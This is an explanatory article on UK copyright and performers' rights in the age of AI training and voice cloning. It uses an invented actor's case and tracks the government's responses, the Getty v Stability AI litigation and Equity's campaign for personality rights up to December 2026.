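The committee's remaining recommendations concern performers, and an invented example makes the law easier to follow. In 2008 an actor called Ruth plays a detective in a British television series. Her contract transfers all her rights in the performance to the producer forever, for every technology "known or yet to be invented", and waives her moral rights. In 2025 the producer gives the episodes to a British AI company, which trains a voice model on her dialogue. The company then sells an audiobook that Ruth did not record, in a voice that listeners take for hers.

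To train the model, the company has to copy the episodes. Section 182A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, *Consent required for copying of recording*, makes it an infringement to copy a recording of a performance without the performer's consent, even if the copy is temporary. Section 191A classes this right as property, and Ruth has transferred it to the producer, so the producer can give the AI company permission.

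The outcome therefore depends on how a court reads the contract. Pavis told MPs in December that a performer is fairly well protected if the contract transfers only the rights that one project needs. Ruth would then keep her other rights, and the AI company would have to ask her permission. But Pavis said that clauses covering all future uses were becoming standard. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee cited a *Financial Times* article from 2023 as evidence that companies had already used pre-AI contracts to justify training, but did not say how often this happened.

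The audiobook is a harder problem. Ruth could not stop it under the CDPA even if her contract were narrow, because it is neither a recording of a live performance, which the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 182* (1988) covers, nor a copy of the episodes. This is the gap the committee found in 2023. Her moral rights would not help, because they do not cover television performances and she has waived them anyway.

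The UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a performer's voice because it can identify her, so she can ask a company what data it holds about her and challenge how it uses them. But Pavis said that the GDPR was not designed for this purpose and does not fit well with performers' rights. Liam Budd of Equity told MPs that regulators needed to enforce it. Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent* reports that the union has since announced large-scale data-access requests.

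Equity wanted Parliament to close the gap by treating the digital cloning of a live performance as "recording" under section 182(1), and the cloning of a recorded one as making "a copy" under section 182A. The first change would apply if somebody cloned Ruth's voice from a stage play. The second would cover the audiobook, because the company cloned her voice from recordings.

Ruth signed away the right in section 182A, so the producer could claim to own the expanded version too. Equity's alternative was a separate right to control the reproduction of performances. That could work better for Ruth if Parliament made it impossible to transfer, as Pavis recommended for any new right. Equity had credited these amendments to Pavis in 2022, so Equity's evidence and Pavis's should not count as independent arguments for them.

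The committee printed Equity's amendments but did not endorse them. Instead, it asked for the six-month review of the CDPA and data protection law, to prevent "unlicensed use of data for AI purposes". That wording describes training AI models, so ministers could complete the review without deciding whether anyone may sell an imitation of Ruth's voice.

The recommendation on old contracts would help Ruth most. If Parliament stopped the producer from treating the 2008 contract as permission for AI use, it would need her agreement to train on her performance, and she could refuse or ask for payment. But the committee referred to "waivers", and Ruth transferred her economic rights, so a law that dealt only with waivers might not cover her. Producers might also object that they had paid for all future uses and that Parliament was rewriting the deal. The committee did not discuss this objection.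 The recommendation also covers only old contracts, so a producer could explicitly ask for AI rights in the next one. Equity was negotiating with broadcasters and producers over new contracts, but Budd said in December that they had not reached agreement.

Requiring developers to license copyright works would not help Ruth. The AI company would need a licence from the series' copyright owner, which in this example is the producer, who has already agreed. Certification might stop a British broadcaster from using her cloned voice in a drama, but it would not apply to an audiobook. The BFI's observatory and hub might teach producers to ask for consent, but would not require them to.

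Under the Beijing Treaty, Ruth could gain moral rights in her television work if the new law covered performances from 2008. If those rights were unwaivable, the producer could not rely on her waiver when she objected to a harmful distortion of a scene. The committee confusingly defined "unwaivable" as "unable to be transferred to any other party". Performers already cannot transfer their moral rights, but they can waive them. The committee then quoted Pavis's warning that media companies would acquire performers' rights, but in the House of Commons transcript she was talking about new rights in a person's likeness. It was Budd who asked for unwaivable moral rights.

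Ruth would need a likeness right to stop the audiobook regardless of what her contract said about the recordings. Pavis suggested creating one as an alternative to amending the existing laws, and Budd pointed to Guernsey, where people can register their image and control its use. The committee reported Equity's view that the UK had an "urgent need" for image rights, but did not recommend creating them.

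## The government's reply and what followed, July 2025 to December 2026

Ministers published their reply to the film and television report on 3 July 2025, almost three months after the report came out. The law firm Reed Smith found that the reply largely dismissed or deferred the committee's proposals and instead highlighted a £75 million package for existing film and television funds.

On licensing, ministers said they were still considering the 11,500 responses to their consultation and "looking afresh at the whole range of options", as Screen Daily reported. They expected transparency measures to be an important part of any future legislation. They did not agree to make developers buy licences.

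Ministers were more definite about the certification scheme. They said a new scheme could restrict innovation, and that making tax incentives more complicated could make them less attractive. The second concern is serious, given how much British production depends on American money. But the committee had also wanted certificates for broadcasters and for productions with National Lottery money, and ministers could have required those without changing the tax rules. Ministers also dwelt on labelling in their reply, but viewers can learn from a label only that a film-maker used AI, not whether the AI company had permission to train on other people's films.

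Dinenage responded in the Commons the same day. According to Hansard, she said the creative industries minister, Sir Chris Bryant, might be called "the Government's very own Dr No", and that on AI the government had "rejected or ignored a raft of proposals" to protect artists' intellectual property and moral rights. She did not list them, but the requests on old contracts, the CDPA review and the Beijing Treaty fit the description. She also wondered whether the culture department disagreed with the committee or just lacked "clout with the Treasury". A lack of clout could explain the answer on tax incentives, but it is a poor explanation for inaction on performers' moral rights, since protecting them would cost the Treasury very little.

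| Request, April 2025 | Reply, July 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the BFI's AI observatory and demonstrator hub | Apparently dismissed or deferred | Funding unconfirmed |
| Set up an AI certification scheme and make it compulsory for broadcasters and for productions with tax relief or lottery money | Concerns about innovation and the appeal of tax incentives | Ministers plan best practice on labelling instead |
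| Abandon the opt-out and require licences for training | All options still open | Ministers no longer prefer an opt-out, but have not required licences |
| Legislate so that old contract waivers do not allow AI use | Apparently dismissed or deferred | Not among the plans ministers announced in March 2026 |
| Review the CDPA and data protection law within six months | Apparently dismissed or deferred | A report on copyright and AI came after eleven months and proposed no change to copyright law |
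| Implement the Beijing Treaty within six months, with unwaivable moral rights | Apparently dismissed or deferred | A minister was still considering options in April 2026 |

### The report of March 2026

The government's reply appeared just after Parliament had finished a long argument about AI. Many members of the House of Lords had tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to stop technology companies from training AI on copyright works without consent. The bill passed in June 2025 without their amendment, but the Act required ministers to publish, within nine months of its becoming law, an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI training.

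Ministers published both on 18 March 2026. In a written statement, they acknowledged that the vast majority of the creative industries had rejected the opt-out and announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option" (UK Parliament, *Copyright and AI Progress*, 2026). They repeated this in May to a Lords committee that had also called for licensing (Wired-Gov, *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026).

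The committee had asked for this in the first half of its licensing recommendation, but the government did not accept the second half, a duty on developers to license the works they train on. According to Chambers, which publishes guides to law firms, ministers thought opinion was too divided and the evidence too limited to justify changing copyright law. They also declined to create a new regulator or impose new regulatory duties at this stage. Commercial developers who copy works in Britain therefore still need a licence, as they did in 2023, and creators still have no special means of finding out who has copied their work.

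Having no preferred option also leaves ministers free to return to an opt-out. If they do, they will face a legal objection that better technology cannot remove. The performers' collecting society BECS (2025) pointed out in its consultation response that the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not let countries make authors' rights depend on any formality. It is debatable whether an opt-out is a formality, but a novelist who must register an objection to keep control of her book could reasonably say that it is.

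In place of legislation, ministers announced four pieces of work:

- a consultation on digital replicas, meaning AI-made imitations of a real person's voice, face or body, to open in the summer;
- a taskforce to propose best practice on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn;
- a review of the ways creators can control their works online, including best practice on input transparency (disclosure by developers of which works they trained on);
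- a working group on whether government should help independent and smaller creative organisations to license their work.

The review and the working group had no deadlines, and ministers did not promise to act on the findings of either. The review would help them decide whether there was "an appropriate role for government". In July 2025 ministers had expected any legislation to include transparency, so their new position was, if anything, a step back.

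The statement was much more specific about support for AI companies. It listed £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to build British AI businesses, £1 billion for public supercomputers and up to £100 million for British-made computing hardware, but gave no figure for any of the four pieces of work. Ministers did mention one practical licensing project, the Creative Content Exchange, which they intend as a marketplace for digitised cultural and creative material. Its pilot began with public institutions, so it may show whether a museum can sell access to its archive. An illustrator who works alone has a different problem, because she must find buyers for her pictures and negotiate with them.

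### Getty Images and models trained abroad

The courts have not settled whether training AI on unlicensed photographs infringes British copyright. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures, in a case that could have answered the question. But by the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it abandoned its claim about training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

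Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which Slaughter and May describe as aimed at later dealings in infringing goods. The CDPA forbids anyone to import or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. For example, a trader who imports pirated DVDs to sell in London can be liable without having copied the film, because every disc contains it.

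Getty wanted the court to treat the model like the disc. The High Court refused in November 2025 because, according to Ward Hadaway, the trained model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over a small number of images generated by early versions of Stable Diffusion that included something resembling its watermark.

The trial judge let Getty appeal on secondary infringement but did not let Stability appeal on the trade marks, according to Popple and Acton (2026). Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* notes that its scope is limited. Because Getty dropped the claim about training, the appeal cannot decide whether a company that trains in Britain needs a licence.

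Getty's appeal could still matter a great deal for models trained abroad. Under the High Court's reasoning, a company can train a model in California on unlicensed British photographs and bring it to the UK without infringing UK copyright, provided the model contains no copies. Courts might treat a model differently if it had memorised a novel closely enough to reproduce it. If Getty wins, importing a model could infringe even if nobody can find a stored photograph in it, and developers would have a strong reason to license British work wherever they train. A developer might still avoid the claim by keeping the model on servers abroad and sending British users only its outputs.

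This is a problem for the committee's licensing recommendation. Even Getty, a large company with expensive lawyers, could not show that anyone had trained on its photographs in Britain. A duty to license before training would not have helped Getty if it applied only to training in the UK. Dinenage had suggested to Bryant a rule on work scraped abroad, which would have helped, but the committee left it out.

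The case also gives some support to techUK, the technology industry's trade body, which wants a clearer right to mine data. Licensing rules that apply only in the UK mainly burden British firms, and a right to mine would at least put those firms on a similar footing to competitors in more permissive countries.

But a right to mine would also remove creators' claims against the only developers clearly covered by British law. It might not bring much AI training to Britain either, since companies choosing where to train also need electricity, chips and engineers. The strongest case for the right depends on evidence that copyright is what keeps developers away, and ministers had concluded in March that the evidence was too limited to justify changing the law.

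### Waiting for the promised work

During 2026 a new prime minister took over and the government reorganised its departments. The culture department became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the name it had used until 2023, and Dinenage's committee became the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. It was less clear which department was responsible for copyright.

Phelan's public petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. More than 10,000 people signed, which obliged the government to respond. Another new department, for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, replied on 27 August that the review of creator control was still considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. A statutory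 duty remained possible, but the government would change copyright law only if it was confident that the changes were workable and would support both industries and the wider economy, a demanding test when the two industries want opposite things.

In an interview with ALCS on 23 September 2026, Dinenage said "we are no further forward than we were two years ago" and accused the government of failing to act. She was right about legislation. But during those two years ministers had proposed the opt-out and then dropped it after fierce opposition, so creators had avoided a loss even though they had gained nothing.

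She found the first licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies encouraging, but thought the lack of regulation had left the industry to sort the matter out by itself. She wanted collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses the work of many creators and shares out the income, so that smaller creators would not "get swallowed up". On transparency, she asked only that the government bring technology companies and rights holders together to discuss what measures should be in place. This was less than the petition wanted and close to what ministers said they were already doing.

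The government appointed its first Freelance Champions, who will support the creative industries' response to a review of working conditions and sit on a joint forum with government and industry. Dinenage welcomed them and recalled that her committee had called for "a freelance champion" in the last Parliament. But the committee had actually asked for a commissioner with powers across departments, and in July 2025 she had told the Commons that the proposed champion was "a long way" from that. The champions have access to ministers, but it is less clear what they can do if ministers ignore them.

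On 13 October, after three years of committee reports, Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, media and online safety. In her letter, the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked six questions, the first of which was which part of government was now responsible for AI and copyright.

She also asked what Murray's department was doing to make sure the government's AI strategy reflected copyright and creators' interests, and how it was supporting collective licensing, including for smaller creators. Her other three questions were about work ministers had promised in March. One was about the consultation on digital replicas, which had not opened in the summer as promised. She also asked whether the labelling taskforce had made any progress and would still produce its interim report in the autumn, and when the review of creator control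 would appear.

Dinenage asked for answers by 30 October. Murray is not known to have replied publicly, and there is no sign that the interim report or the review had come out by early December.

### Rights over a voice and a face

The delay to the consultation matters most to performers, because an imitation can harm them even if the developer licensed every recording used to make it. On 30 November, the actors' union Equity published an open letter asking Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, for "personality rights" over a person's voice, likeness, mannerisms and movements. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman were among 5,000 members who signed, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026). The entertainment journalist Jacob Bryant put the total at more than 6,000 in *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat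 AI Deepfakes* (2026).

Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) describes Equity's plan. The plan would let everyone, including politicians and the general public, object to unauthorised replicas and to false attribution. Professional performers would also have a property right that let them license their likeness for agreed uses and periods.

This would fill the gap that the committee identified in 2023 and did not ask ministers to close in 2025. Ruth, the invented actor with the cloned voice, could object to the audiobook whatever her old contract said. The right's effect would still depend on how it was drafted. If performers could sell it outright, producers might demand it in every contract, and later performers in Ruth's position would be no better off. Licences limited to particular uses and periods would avoid that, but only if Parliament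 made the limits compulsory.

The letter overstates its case when it claims that "there are no protections in place" against lifelike replicas. UK law already bans creating or sharing fake intimate images of someone without their permission, and abusive sexualised videos of women are one of the letter's main examples. Equity's own petition page, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, says enforcement of copyright and data protection law is "completely lacking", which implies that some legal protection exists.

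Inquisitr quoted John Enser, a copyright lawyer at the firm CMS, as saying that performers have "no direct protections" against digital replicas. He said that anyone who uses an actor's voice to make a deepfake has probably infringed intellectual property rights, but that those rights may belong to a film studio. The studio can then decide whether to sue, and it may have no reason to if it made the replica or sold the recordings.

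Equity has also tried to protect its members by contract. Creamer (2026), in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, reported on 17 November that the union had negotiated collective protections for UK film and television with Pact, the producers' trade body. Members had until 30 November to vote on the agreement. One of its four parts on AI covers digital replicas, but Equity did not obtain safeguards on deleting them, so an actor may have little control over a scan after filming ends. An agreement with producers also cannot bind a stranger who clones a voice from a television broadcast.

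The Beijing Treaty, which the committee had wanted in force within six months, would not stop that stranger either. BECS noted that Britain had committed in its trade agreements to implementing the treaty. Moral rights aside, ministers may be hesitating because the treaty applies the three-step test to exceptions to performers' rights, so ratifying it could make a broad exception for AI training harder to defend.

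The culture department has said it will look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation". Inquisitr, which uses AI tools to produce its stories, reported that the department now expected to open the consultation on digital replicas before the end of 2026. Ministers would then have to read the responses, choose a policy and get a bill through Parliament, so performers are unlikely to have a new right before late 2027.
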